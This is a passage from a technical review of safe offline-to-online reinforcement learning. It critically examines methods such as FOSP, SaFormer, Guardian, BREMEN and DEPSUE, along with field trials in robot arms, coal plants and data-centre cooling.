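Chen and colleagues name Guided Online Distillation as the only earlier work on safe offline-to-online learning, overlooking SaFormer's fine-tuning experiment from 2023. Guided Online Distillation follows the JSRL approach, but its guide is a large decision transformer built on GPT-2. Chen and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because the other methods use much smaller networks, and tested JSRL instead. JSRL did poorly with a small CPQ policy, but because results depend on the quality of the guide, this does not show how the larger system would have done.

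Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, adapt PEX to robots that rely on camera images. Their method uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how the description, the reward and the cost will change after an action. It works as follows:

1. Train the world model on the log, then let the policy practise in imagined sequences of 15 steps.
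2. Estimate u, the probability of avoiding every future violation from the current state.
3. Imitate logged actions with weight u · exp(β₁Ar) + (1 − u) · exp(−β₂Ac). Ar and Ac measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the policy's average in that state. Reward dominates the weight where u is close to 1, and cost where it is close to 0.
4. When online learning starts, freeze this policy and train a new one next to it. At each step both propose an action, and the method picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / T).

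The score is Qr(s, a)/R_max − Qc(s, a)/C_max, where R_max and C_max are the largest possible total reward and cost. It doesn't include the cost limit. On the two-setting machine, always using B scores 200/200 − 20/100 = 0.8, while always using A scores 100/200 = 0.5. The rule therefore selects B, even though always using B incurs four times the permitted cost.

The strength of this preference depends on T. With the listed value of 10, the rule would pick B's policy only 50.7% of the time. If 10 is instead the inverse of the temperature, the figure would be 95%. In either case, the rule does little to protect the machine. FOSP's safety probably comes more from how it trains each policy than from how it chooses between them.

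### FOSP against online learning in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with images as input. Each log had 600 trajectories, a third each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. The table shows averages over the five tasks, calculated from the results for each task. (For FOSP's final reward, the paper itself gives an average of 16.6, which does not match its own figures.)

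| Method | New training steps | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSP, offline only | 0 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| FOSP, fine-tuned | 0.5 million | 16.2 | 0.5 |
| SafeDreamer, fine-tuned | 0.5 million | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| FOSP, from scratch | 0.5 million | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| FOSP, from scratch | 1 million | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| SafeDreamer with planning, from scratch | 0.5 million | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, from scratch | 10 million | 7.5 | 27.6 |
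| CPO, from scratch | 10 million | 14.5 | 51.8 |

SafeDreamer is an earlier safe reinforcement learning method that uses a world model. Its planning version compares possible action sequences before acting. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are older online methods without a world model.

Fine-tuning reduces the amount of new data needed. After 100,000 steps, the fine-tuned policy had higher reward and lower cost than FOSP trained from scratch for a million steps on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, PointButton1, both its reward and its cost were higher.

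The size of the benefit depends on the online baseline. With the same 0.5 million new steps, fine-tuned FOSP earns 7.2 more reward than FOSP from scratch, but only 3.2 more than SafeDreamer with planning. The comparison with FOSP from scratch isolates the effect of the logged data, but a user deciding whether to use that data needs a comparison with the best online method. Marvel's from-scratch baseline may also be weak, since SAC-Lag had 300,000 environment steps in BallCircle, while the standard library uses 1.5 million.

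Online learners have also improved since these experiments. COX-Q, the method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), needs no log and constrains cost during exploration. Marvel and FOSP predate it, so their results don't show how much a log would still help compared with a current online learner.

FOSP also had unusually helpful logs. The safe third of them came from a SafeDreamer policy trained on the same task for 1.5 million steps, longer than any of the world-model runs from scratch. An operator with such a policy could keep using it, so it would have been a natural reference policy for the comparison.

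In PointGoal1, cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 over the first 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, then fell to 0.3 by 100,000. In the other four tasks, cost was lower after 20,000 steps than at the start. Cao and colleagues also plot the average cost per step over all of training, which they call cost regret. Because it counts every training episode, it includes the cost incurred during data collection, which Marvel's main table leaves out.

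Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned on a different task, moving from offline training on PointGoal1 to PointGoal2, which has more obstacles and more kinds of them. Cost was slightly higher at first and then fell quickly, with better results than SafeDreamer. When they instead kept the task and changed only how the scene looked, the robot failed to recognise hazards and goals and struggled to complete the task. Unfamiliar images can thus cause more difficulty than additional hazards. They also fine-tuned the method on a real robot arm.

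### Fine-tuning to a stricter limit

*SaFormer* uses new episodes to meet a cost limit lower than the cost of any episode in the log. Its sequence model proposes several actions for a given limit, and a critic rejects those that it predicts will exceed the remaining budget. The fine-tuning procedure gives the model a lower limit than the one it has to meet, runs an episode, labels it with the cost it incurred and adds it to the log. Training then continues on the enlarged log, with a minimum level of randomness in the policy to keep it exploring.

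The experiment used a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with total motor torque as the cost. The researchers first removed every logged trajectory with a cost below 3,928, then tested the following limits:

| Cost limit | Cost before fine-tuning | Cost after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 4,046 | 3,656 |
| 3,800 | 4,139 | 3,722 |
| 3,900 | 4,164 | 3,837 |
| 4,257 | 4,234 | 4,203 |

The experiment used 200 new trajectories to meet these and five other limits. The original log had only 202, so about half of the final training data was new. The experiment did not include a comparison with another method that received the same 200 trajectories, so it is unclear whether the lowered target helped or whether any retraining on the new episodes would have worked.

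The paper also omits the rewards from this experiment. The fine-tuned model learned to use less torque, but it may have done so by running much more slowly. In the purely offline tests on the same dataset, reward fell from 3,712 to 2,203 as the limit tightened.

### Recovery policies and guardians

Marvel and SaFormer train the policy itself to be safe. An alternative is to let it seek reward and intervene when it proposes something dangerous. Recovery RL, as Cao and colleagues describe it, uses the log to train a cost critic with the update

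Qc(s, a) ← c + (1 − c) γ Qc(s′, a′),

where c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first violation, so Qc estimates the discounted probability that one will occur. During online learning, the task policy acts as long as Qc is below a threshold. Above it, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers towards safer states.

This design needs a log with plenty of violations, because without any the critic would predict zero everywhere and the recovery policy would never act. FOSP's world model has the same weakness. When Cao and colleagues trained it only on safe trajectories, the policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, because the model predicted no cost in any state. When they used only unsafe trajectories, the policy became too cautious to complete the task. Mixing in random behaviour reduced both problems.

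In the FOSP experiments, a model-based version of Recovery RL averaged a reward of 6.9 and a cost of 0.9 after fine-tuning. It was slightly safer than fine-tuned SafeDreamer but earned little more than half the reward. Cao and colleagues built this version themselves, so the original method may perform differently.

The method in *Guardian*, RLPD-GX, replaces the learned cost critic with a fixed rule. A function g(s, a) returns 1 if an action is allowed in a state and 0 if it is not. The learner proposes an action a, and a guardian executes the nearest allowed one:

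a_exec = the allowed action a′ with the smallest ‖a′ − a‖²

The critics also estimate future reward using only allowed actions. Training starts with mostly logged data and gradually moves to equal shares of logged and new data.

The paper proves that repeated value updates converge to the best value function under the rule, using a standard contraction argument in which each update multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most γ. This shows that the guardian does not destabilise learning, but safety during collection comes entirely from g, which must be correct, available before training and defined for states that the log does not contain. To keep a car from going too fast to stop, for example, g must rule out the acceleration several steps earlier. At least one action must also be allowed in every state, or the guardian has nothing to execute.

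A rule of this kind does not directly express a limit on expected total cost. On the two-setting machine, forbidding B gives a reward of 100 and no cost, while allowing it leads the learner to use B every time and incur a cost of 20. To permit the best policy, the state would have to include a count of earlier uses of B, and g would have to block B after the 25th. Writing that rule would require already knowing that each use incurs an average cost of 0.2, which could not be established from the log.

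The main test is Atari-100k, a set of 26 video games with 100,000 steps of interaction each. RLPD-GX's reported average normalised score is 3.02, 45% above earlier hybrid methods. Game scores measure reward, so this is not evidence of safety. Atari actions are also joystick commands, and there is no obvious way to define which command is nearest to another. The paper's account of rival methods also needs some caution, because it wrongly describes RLPD as confining exploration to the logged distribution.

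Because the guardian blocks forbidden actions, the learner never observes their consequences. Its policy update still ranks all actions, including forbidden ones whose values the critic has to extrapolate. The learner may therefore keep proposing dangerous actions throughout training and, if the guardian is later removed, take them because it never learned to avoid them.

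## Experiments in choosing what data to collect and in repeated collection

Fine-tuning collects whatever data the current policy produces, even if the log already contains plenty of similar data. In *Collect & Infer*, Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should treat data collection as a separate problem and look for the smallest dataset from which a given algorithm can learn the best policy. Because the behaviour that collects such data may perform the task poorly, they propose judging a learner by its performance after collection has finished. Under a cost limit, this measure would omit the cost incurred during collection.

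### Steering new data towards gaps in the log

*Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement* (Dukkipati, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) gives the learner a log and a fixed number of new transitions. The learner can choose where each new episode starts, which actions to take and when to stop. In one task, a simulated roundabout, the logged cars all leave by the north or east exit. The largest reward is at the west exit, so a learner that stays close to the log will never find it.

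To locate such gaps, the method trains five neural networks on the log. Each turns a state into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives consecutive states similar embeddings and unrelated states different ones, and it also trains each network to predict the next state's embedding from the current state and action. The uncertainty of a state is the largest disagreement between any two networks:

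uncertainty(s) = max over j, k of ‖E_j(s) − E_k(s)‖²

The networks should agree where the log has plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, but the training loss doesn't guarantee this. Rotating all of one network's embeddings moves them away from the other networks' embeddings without changing its loss, so two equally good networks could disagree about states with plenty of data. In the maze tasks, the measured uncertainty was still highest where data was missing.

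Collection then works as follows:

1. The simulator offers several possible starting states, and the learner picks the most uncertain one.
2. At each step, with probability ε, the learner samples several actions near the one its policy prefers and takes the most uncertain. Otherwise it follows the policy.
3. The episode ends early if it reaches a state with low uncertainty, which saves the budget for less familiar states.
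4. After 5,000 new transitions, the policy and the five networks train again on the log and all the new data.

Dukkipati and colleagues compare this with ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from the task's usual states and explores with the offline policy. They also compare it with a method that explores using random network distillation (RND), an older and less direct way to estimate uncertainty. The table shows average scores.

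| Tasks | Offline only | Fine-tuning | RND | Active collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without data near the goal (3) | −2.7 | 35.1 | 23.4 | 177.8 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot (6) | 47.2 | 51.2 | 43.9 | 58.7 |
| Simulated walking (6) | 38.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| Roundabout | 0.0 | 72.1 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| Four-legged robot on stairs | 23.1 | 34.6 | 46.7 | 59.0 |

The abstract reports up to 75% fewer interactions than the baselines. That figure comes from one maze, where active collection matched the best fine-tuning score with a quarter of the new data. The median reduction is 50% across the 16 tasks with a measurable reduction, and the comparison on the remaining task was inconclusive.

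Nearly four fifths of the total gain over fine-tuning comes from the three mazes in the first row. The researchers removed the logged data near the goal in these mazes, so exploring the gaps was bound to help. On the walking tasks, where they removed trajectories at random, the average gain was only 3.4 points.

Much of the benefit also comes from the choice of starting state. In the hardest maze, following the offline policy from uncertain starting states scored 139.9, and adding uncertain actions raised this to 176.3. But uncertain actions from the usual starting state scored −1.5, below the 25.0 for random actions. This contradicts the paper's claim that its exploration policy helps however the starting states are chosen.

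Engineers can rarely put a physical machine in any state they choose, so Dukkipati and colleagues tested a version in which a separate policy, trained on the log, first travels from the usual start to a familiar state near the uncertain one. They report that this version still beat fine-tuning in the mazes.

The test in the last row of the table is one of the few in which the environment changed. The log came from a robot walking on flat ground. The learner then collected data in a simulator where 15 of 49 squares had stairs or obstacles, and the final test used terrain with only five flat squares.

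None of these experiments had a cost limit. On the two-setting machine, the method would seek out B. With ε = 0.5 and an offline policy that uses only A, a batch of 5,000 steps would include about 2,500 uses of B, for an expected cost of 10 per episode, twice the limit. The first few dozen uses would reveal the danger, but the method doesn't retrain until the batch is complete.

### One budget for evaluation and fine-tuning

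Bozkurt and colleagues use their single interaction budget to improve the candidate policies as well as to choose among them. Let v(i, j) be the expected reward of candidate i after j rounds of fine-tuning, and N the number of rounds the budget allows. The aim is to minimise

regret = max over i and j ≤ N of v(i, j) − estimated value of the policy kept

Reaching the maximum would require knowing in advance which candidate would become best and spending the whole budget on it. Regret here depends only on the final choice, unlike the cumulative regret in the Cal-QL experiments.

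Each round uses 4,000 transitions for training one candidate and 1,000 for evaluating it. The method fits a straight line to that candidate's last few scores and extends it a few rounds to get a forecast m. It also calculates a prediction interval s, which is wider if the recent scores are scattered around the line. The next round goes to the candidate with the smallest value of

(best score so far − m) / s

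The method widens every candidate's interval by the same factor until one candidate's upper bound reaches the best score so far, and that candidate gets the next round. If the best score is 80, a candidate with a forecast of 70 and an interval of 5 reaches it at a factor of 2. Another with a forecast of 50 and an interval of 20 reaches it at a factor of 1.5, so the method chooses the second. This is an upper-confidence rule in which the size of the bonus adjusts automatically.

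Bozkurt and colleagues ran experiments on 23 datasets with four random seeds each. For each dataset, they trained 16 candidates offline, using four algorithms with four settings each. They compared their active method with fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate and with dividing the budget equally among all 16. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy that any candidate could have reached within the budget.

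| Tasks | One, 1 million transitions | All | Active | One, 750,000 transitions | All | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 67.0 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 66.5 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Swimmer | 48.9 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 47.7 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| Hopper | 53.0 | 33.8 | 87.2 | 49.9 | 32.3 | 68.9 |
| Ant | 40.2 | 22.2 | 53.6 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 44.8 |
| All 23 datasets | 64.3 | 63.1 | 82.3 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 76.6 |

With the larger budget, fine-tuning every candidate gives each about 12 rounds. That is enough in the mazes, but the walking robots take longer to start improving. The active method does well on both because it drops candidates that aren't improving and uses most of the budget on those that are.

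The method is weaker when no candidate improves early, as in Swimmer and Ant, because it can use up the budget trying one candidate after another. A smaller budget makes this worse. With 750,000 transitions, fine-tuning one random candidate beat it on three of the 23 datasets, including one for Hopper by 55.4 to 45.7. The abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms the baselines is therefore true of the averages but not of every dataset. The results also vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 25 points on some datasets.

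A stronger baseline would first evaluate all 16 candidates and then fine-tune the best one, which Bozkurt and colleagues describe as standard practice. Evaluating each candidate once would take 16,000 transitions, less than 2% of the larger budget. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the forecasts and how much from not choosing at random.

It is also unclear how much the logged data contributed. In Hopper, the best of the 16 offline policies scored an average of 1.1, barely above a random policy. The tables don't include a learner trained from scratch for comparison.

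Performance also depends on the window, the number of recent scores used in each forecast. According to the text, the main experiments use a window of 3. The ablation compares windows of 3, 5, 6 and 7 with an unlisted reference, presumably 4, and a window of 3 scores 5.6 points lower than the reference on average.

Because only the final policy counts toward regret, a procedure with low regret can take large risks early. Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two candidates over three rounds. The safer one has a 90% chance of producing a policy worth 1, and otherwise produces one worth 0. The riskier one has a 10% chance of producing a policy worth 3 and a 10% chance of one worth 2, and otherwise produces one worth 0. The best plan tries the riskier candidate first and falls back on the safer one if that fails. If a policy worth 0 crashed the machine, this plan would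 have an 80% chance of a crash in the first round, but the crash would not change its regret.

The experiments measure only reward. Adding a cost limit would also require longer evaluations, because 1,000 transitions is at most one full-length episode in the walking tasks. Even 20 episodes can miss a policy's rare but large costs, as the benchmark results showed.

### Fewer policies, larger batches

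Active collection can change the policy very often. Matsushima and colleagues argue that every new policy carries a risk on a real system, because safe learning methods rarely keep their guarantees when they use neural networks. They therefore measure deployment efficiency by I, the number of policies that collect data. Sample efficiency depends on the total number of transitions, which is I × B if each policy collects B transitions. Lower numbers are better for both measures.

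Their method, BREMEN, starts with a random policy and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy for B transitions and add them to the dataset.
2. Train five neural networks on the whole dataset to predict the next state.
3. Train a policy to imitate the latest batch, and use it as the starting point for the new policy.
4. Improve the new policy in imagined episodes, using a randomly chosen network to predict each step. A limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps each update small.

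BREMEN has no explicit penalty for moving away from the data. It relies on starting from the imitation policy and taking small steps. Matsushima and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy can move, but the bound grows by √(δ/2) with every update. With 2,000 updates and δ = 0.05, as in their Ant experiment, it reaches about 316. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. Their experiments provide better evidence, because BREMEN's policies stayed closer to the last deployed policy than those of variants with an explicit penalty.

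In tests on four walking robots, with batches of 100,000 or 200,000 transitions, BREMEN learned successful policies in five deployments for two of the robots and ten for the other two. With the same limit on deployments, soft actor-critic, an older model-based method and two offline algorithms applied repeatedly often made little progress. When soft actor-critic could update its policy after every step, it learned from fewer transitions than BREMEN but needed between 100,000 and 500,000 deployments.

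Repeated offline learning requires a method that works with small datasets, because it starts with only the first batch. On 50,000 logged transitions from HalfCheetah, BREMEN achieved a reward of 5,823, compared with 4,230 for behaviour cloning and 1,319 for BCQ. On Ant, however, BREMEN achieved 1,347 and BCQ 1,329, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds.

The count of five or ten deployments also excludes tuning. Matsushima and colleagues searched over three lengths of imagined episode and five values of δ. Trying every combination with five deployments each would take 75 in total.

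Collection can incur a high cost even with few deployments. BREMEN collects its first batch with a random policy. On the two-setting machine, 100,000 random steps would incur a total cost of about 10,000 before the first update. Starting from a safe offline policy would avoid this. Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining deployments may still be risky, and they did not measure the harm any of them caused.

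### Varied policies within the range of the data

If a machine runs one policy for a whole round, much of the data may be repetitive. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, instead train ten policies per round at Siemens. All ten run on the system, their data joins the log, and the next round begins. Each round minimises

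loss = −reward + α_s · (penalty for unfamiliar actions) − α_d · diversity

where the weights α_s and α_d set the importance of the last two terms.

To define unfamiliar actions, the method fits a normal distribution to the logged actions in each state. With a single action variable a, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

max(0, δ − exp(−(a − μ)² / (2σ²)))

For example, with δ = 0.5 the policy can choose any action within about 1.18 standard deviations of the mean without a penalty. Beyond that, a large α_s should make the penalty outweigh any extra reward.

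Diversity is the smallest average distance between the predicted trajectories of any two policies. Najib and colleagues use the smallest distance because maximising the average across all pairs can produce one extreme policy and leave the others nearly identical. One of the ten policies is trained without regard to diversity, so the operator always has a policy trained only for reward and safety.

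If an expert can specify safe ranges for the machine's sensor readings, a stricter alternative is to rescale each action so that the next state stays within those ranges. This works only for variables that the actions change in a known, linear way.

Najib and colleagues tested both versions on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator of common problems in industrial control. The actions change three variables called velocity, gain and shift. In the first experiment, the log contained 1,000 random steps with all three variables between 30 and 70, and the method enforced those limits. In the second, the log came from a simple controller with 33% randomness, and the method used the penalty for unfamiliar actions. Each round added 2,000 steps. The table shows negative reward, so lower is better. (The paper calls this "cost", but it is not a separate safety cost with a limit.)

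| Round | Fixed ranges, no diversity | Fixed ranges, diversity | Penalty, no diversity | Penalty, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 | 199.8 | 198.7 |
| 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 | 197.4 | 197.0 |
| 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 | 196.8 | 194.0 |
| 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 | – | – |

Repeated collection clearly helps in the first experiment, where the result improves by about 15 to 22 more points after the first round. In the second experiment, most of the improvement comes in the first round, which is ordinary offline learning from the original log.

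The evidence for diversity is weaker. Its advantage in the last round of the first experiment is 6.2 points, only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. The number of repetitions per experiment is also small, whether it is three, as in the text, or six, as in the table's caption. Diversity did make the results more consistent between repetitions, and in the first experiment it also brought the learned model's predictions closer to the real results.

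The table covers only the policy that ignores diversity, while the other nine collect 90% of the new data, so it doesn't show how well the system performed during collection. An operator would need the other nine policies' results too, because all ten run on the machine.

The penalty for unfamiliar actions also weakens over time. As the ten policies add varied actions to the log, σ grows, and doubling σ doubles the range of actions without a penalty. Najib and colleagues note this effect and suggest that it encourages diversity. Under a cost limit, the effect would be dangerous, because an action that incurred a high cost in one round would become more familiar, and therefore more acceptable, in the next.

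### Exploring under a cost limit

A learner would often learn most from the actions whose safety cost it knows least about, such as B on the two-setting machine. A learner that seeks uncertainty will try B and may cause harm, while one that stays within familiar data may never find out whether B is useful. None of the four methods described so far measures a separate safety cost during collection. The fixed ranges from Najib and colleagues come closest to a safety guarantee, but an expert must know the safe states in advance.

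Other researchers require safety during data collection. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every policy used during learning to be safe, and applies this to hard constraints on each state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has the same requirement for CMDPs. A learner may earn little reward while it explores, but it must meet the cost limit in every episode.

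*ActSafe* (2024) combines this with active collection. It keeps a set of policies estimated to be safe and explores uncertain states only with those policies. As new data reduces the uncertainty, the set can expand to include policies previously too uncertain. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles unknown dynamics by enforcing the cost limit across several sampled models of the environment.

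On the two-setting machine, a learner with no logged uses of B can safely use it only five times in the first episode, as in the earlier example. If one of those uses incurs a cost, the 95% upper bound on B's cost rate falls to about 0.66, which allows seven uses in the next episode. If costs continue to occur at about the true rate, the learner reaches a total of 100 uses after about nine episodes, and its expected cost never exceeds 4 per episode. Using B throughout a single episode would provide the same information at an expected cost of 20. The total cost is about the same either way, so on this machine the safety rule spreads the harm over more episodes without reducing it.

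When no exploratory policy can pass such a test, the algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) runs a known safe policy until its estimates improve. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the constraint, and the number of times it needs the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also falls back on a safe policy when the cost so far requires it. An offline policy might serve as the fallback, but only if someone has verified its safety, because a policy trained on a misleading log can be dangerous, like the one that learned to use B all the time.

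COX-Q, the online method from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, uses neural networks. It estimates uncertainty from critics that predict a distribution of outcomes, and uses the estimate to choose exploratory actions. When changes to an action that would raise reward would also raise cost, it adjusts the action to resolve the conflict. It also adapts how far exploration can move from the current policy to control cost during training. The paper reports that COX-Q kept cost under control during data collection on speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks.

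*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines logged data with cautious deployment. Its method, PLS, first trains a policy offline that takes target returns as inputs, much like CDT. It then chooses targets that should be safe by fitting Gaussian processes, which estimate a quantity and its uncertainty, to results from deployment. With a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only method in the comparison to meet the limit on every task. The paper acknowledges that a few deployments may still be unsafe, because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process isn't always available.

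PLS uses new episodes to adjust the inputs of an existing policy, so it needs to learn much less from them than a method that retrains the policy. But it can choose only among behaviours that the offline policy has already learned. If that policy has never learned to use B, no target will make it do so reliably.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) studies a system that must decide whether to recommend new items. Its method, DEPSUE, starts with a conservative policy and permits more new actions only when there is enough safety margin. Two versions of an ordinary offline method violated the safety constraint in all 30 simulated runs, while DEPSUE violated it in none. With only 30 runs, DEPSUE's true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. When tested with one, two and five deployments, DEPSUE explored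 more new actions as the number of deployments increased.

This result conflicts with BREMEN's aim of using as few deployments as possible, because a cautious method can relax its limits only between rounds. On the two-setting machine with no logged uses of B, a single round of ten episodes would allow only five uses of B per episode. With a second round, the learner could raise the limit to about 15 per episode, because the first round would have provided 50 observations of B.

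## Trials on robots and industrial plants

In a simulator, researchers can start every method from the same state and run even those that turn out to be dangerous. The operator of a working plant will usually allow a new method to be compared only with the controller already in use. Training from scratch on the plant is not an option because it begins with random actions. According to Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the company trained its cooling policy in a simulator because a policy learned online could breach service requirements or let servers overheat.

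Physical trials remain rare. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes this to strict safety and stability requirements in industrial process control. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployed cooling systems.

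### A robot arm and unfamiliar obstacles

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP, their world-model method, on a robot arm that had to touch a target inside a 25 cm square without touching any obstacles. The policy received a small camera image and the position of the arm's tip. A person created the log by steering the arm through 200 trajectories of 80 steps each. The arm reached the target in 160 of them and touched an obstacle in 50. The cost was 1 at every step from first contact until the obstacle stopped moving.

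After offline training, the arm was tested on three new tasks with differently shaped obstacles, a differently shaped target or more obstacles. The table shows how often it reached the target and how often it hit an obstacle, with 20 tests per entry.

| Task | Before fine-tuning (reached / hit) | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 50% | 45% / 40% | 65% / 20% |
| 2 | 30% / 50% | 35% / 45% | 60% / 30% |
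| 3 | 20% / 60% | 40% / 40% | 50% / 20% |

Twenty tests per task are too few to judge each task separately. If fine-tuning had no effect, a difference as large as the one in task 1 would occur about 10% of the time. Over all three tasks, though, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fine-tuned policy still hit an obstacle in almost a quarter of its tests.

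The paper gives the length of fine-tuning as 40 gradient steps in one place, 40 trials in another and 40 iterations in a third. If fine-tuning lasted 40 episodes per task, its collision rates imply about 50 collisions in total, as many as in the whole log.

For the robot comparison with SafeDreamer, Cao and colleagues show example paths but give no success or collision rates. They write in the appendix that FOSP learned with zero constraint violations, but this can only be true of those examples, since the table shows collision rates of 20–30% after fine-tuning. They also give no rates for the original task, so it is unclear how many of the early collisions were due to the unfamiliar objects. They compared fine-tuning with training from scratch only in simulation.

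### Combustion in coal-fired power plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends valve and fan settings at four Chinese power plants. The team includes all three designers of CPQ. Each plant's log covers one to two years and contains one to two million records, with 100–170 state variables and 30–50 actions. The team left out older data because the equipment had since changed or deteriorated.

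The problem is treated as a CMDP whose reward gives combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions a weight of 0.2. Violations of the load, internal pressure and temperature requirements all add to one weighted cost with a single limit, so the policy could violate the pressure requirement more often if it violated the temperature requirement less.

A neural network first learns to simulate the plant from the log. The policy then trains on real and simulated data with a Lagrange multiplier. To avoid relying on bad simulations, the method adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discards a transition if the prediction changes too much. It then estimates the density p of each remaining state–action pair in the log and lowers the reward of rare ones:

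r ← r / (1 + κ · max(0, p_min − p))

The simulated cost stays the same. If the simulator underestimates the cost of a rare action, the cost critic learns the same error, and only the lower reward discourages the policy from taking that action.

In the trials, human operators adjusted the plant according to the policy's recommendations. Zhan and colleagues report six tests at two of the plants, each lasting one to about two hours at a fixed load. Peak efficiency in each test was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. A gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

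Reporting the maximum exaggerates the gain. If efficiency fluctuated randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 12 independent readings would still be 0.33 points above the starting value on average. Other measurements suggest combustion did improve. In one test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, and in another, the carbon content of the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

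Because these before-and-after tests were so short, the weather and the coal probably changed little. But an operator who watches combustion closely for an hour might improve it without recommendations. Sessions with the same operators and no recommendations would have tested this. Zhan and colleagues say that all four plants operated safely, but they do not report how often the plants violated the requirements or how close they came to doing so. Their numerical test of the cost limit used the simulated HalfCheetah robot.

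### Cooling a working data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let their policy directly set the fan speeds and cold-water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms every five minutes. The training logs covered 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). They came from PID controllers, which respond to the latest temperature error, its running total and its rate of change. Engineers had rarely changed the controllers' temperature settings, so the logs contained little variety.

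The safety limit was 25°C in the cold aisles, the corridors that supply air to the servers. The method has no separate cost critic or multiplier. Instead, the reward includes a penalty for each temperature sensor, proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

This is about 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. A large enough energy saving could therefore outweigh a violation. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty may not ensure safety under some conditions and suggest a dedicated safe offline method as future work.

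The operator first let the policy control four units per room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The table shows the air-cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller and period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5 and 6 May | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| Policy on some units, 7–9 May | 3.62, 3.68, 3.63 | 5.16, 5.18, 5.19 |
| Policy on some units, 23–29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
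| Policy on all units, 30 October–1 November (B) or 11–12 November (A) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The May comparison is the most convincing because its periods were only days apart, covered the same hours and had similar server loads. In it, the policy lowered the ratio by 14–18%. The largest reported savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing autumn runs with PID control in May, when the weather and the equipment may have been different. To see whether the policy affected the system that supplies the units with cold water, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also compared the hours before and after the policy took over all the units in the autumn. The ratio fell while server load, water temperature and pump frequency stayed about the same, so the change of season probably does not explain the whole saving.

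Dividing by server energy does not fully correct for load. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so the ratio could change with load even under the same controller. But in a later test, the ratio under PID control was almost constant across loads, so differences in load probably explain little of the saving.

The saving covers only the air-cooling units. In Room B, their average power fell from about 37 to 30 kW, a drop equal to about 1% of the power used by the servers and units together. The policy also tended to open the cold-water valves slightly wider, which could shift some of the cooling work to the chillers. The stable pump frequency suggests that this effect was small, but the paper does not report the chillers' energy use.

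Longer runs can include more varied conditions without making the comparison much stronger. The policy controlled four units in Room B from 17 June to 1 July, and PID controlled them from 2 to 16 July. The policy used less energy than PID at every server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25°C. Each run lasted 336 hours, but there was only one switch between controllers, so anything else that changed in early July would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the policy.

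One test avoided this problem by running the two controllers at the same time on different units while the load on a server rack dropped sharply and then rose. The policy adjusted its fan speed, while PID kept its own constant. But units in the same room can affect each other's temperature readings, so the comparison was not fully independent.

The researchers report no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. Even if every hour were an independent test, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in about 13 hours per year. The true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring hours are similar. In the early stages, PID also controlled the other units in the room, which could have compensated for the policy's mistakes. PID also had no violations in its two-week run, so comparing the two cannot show which controller is safer.

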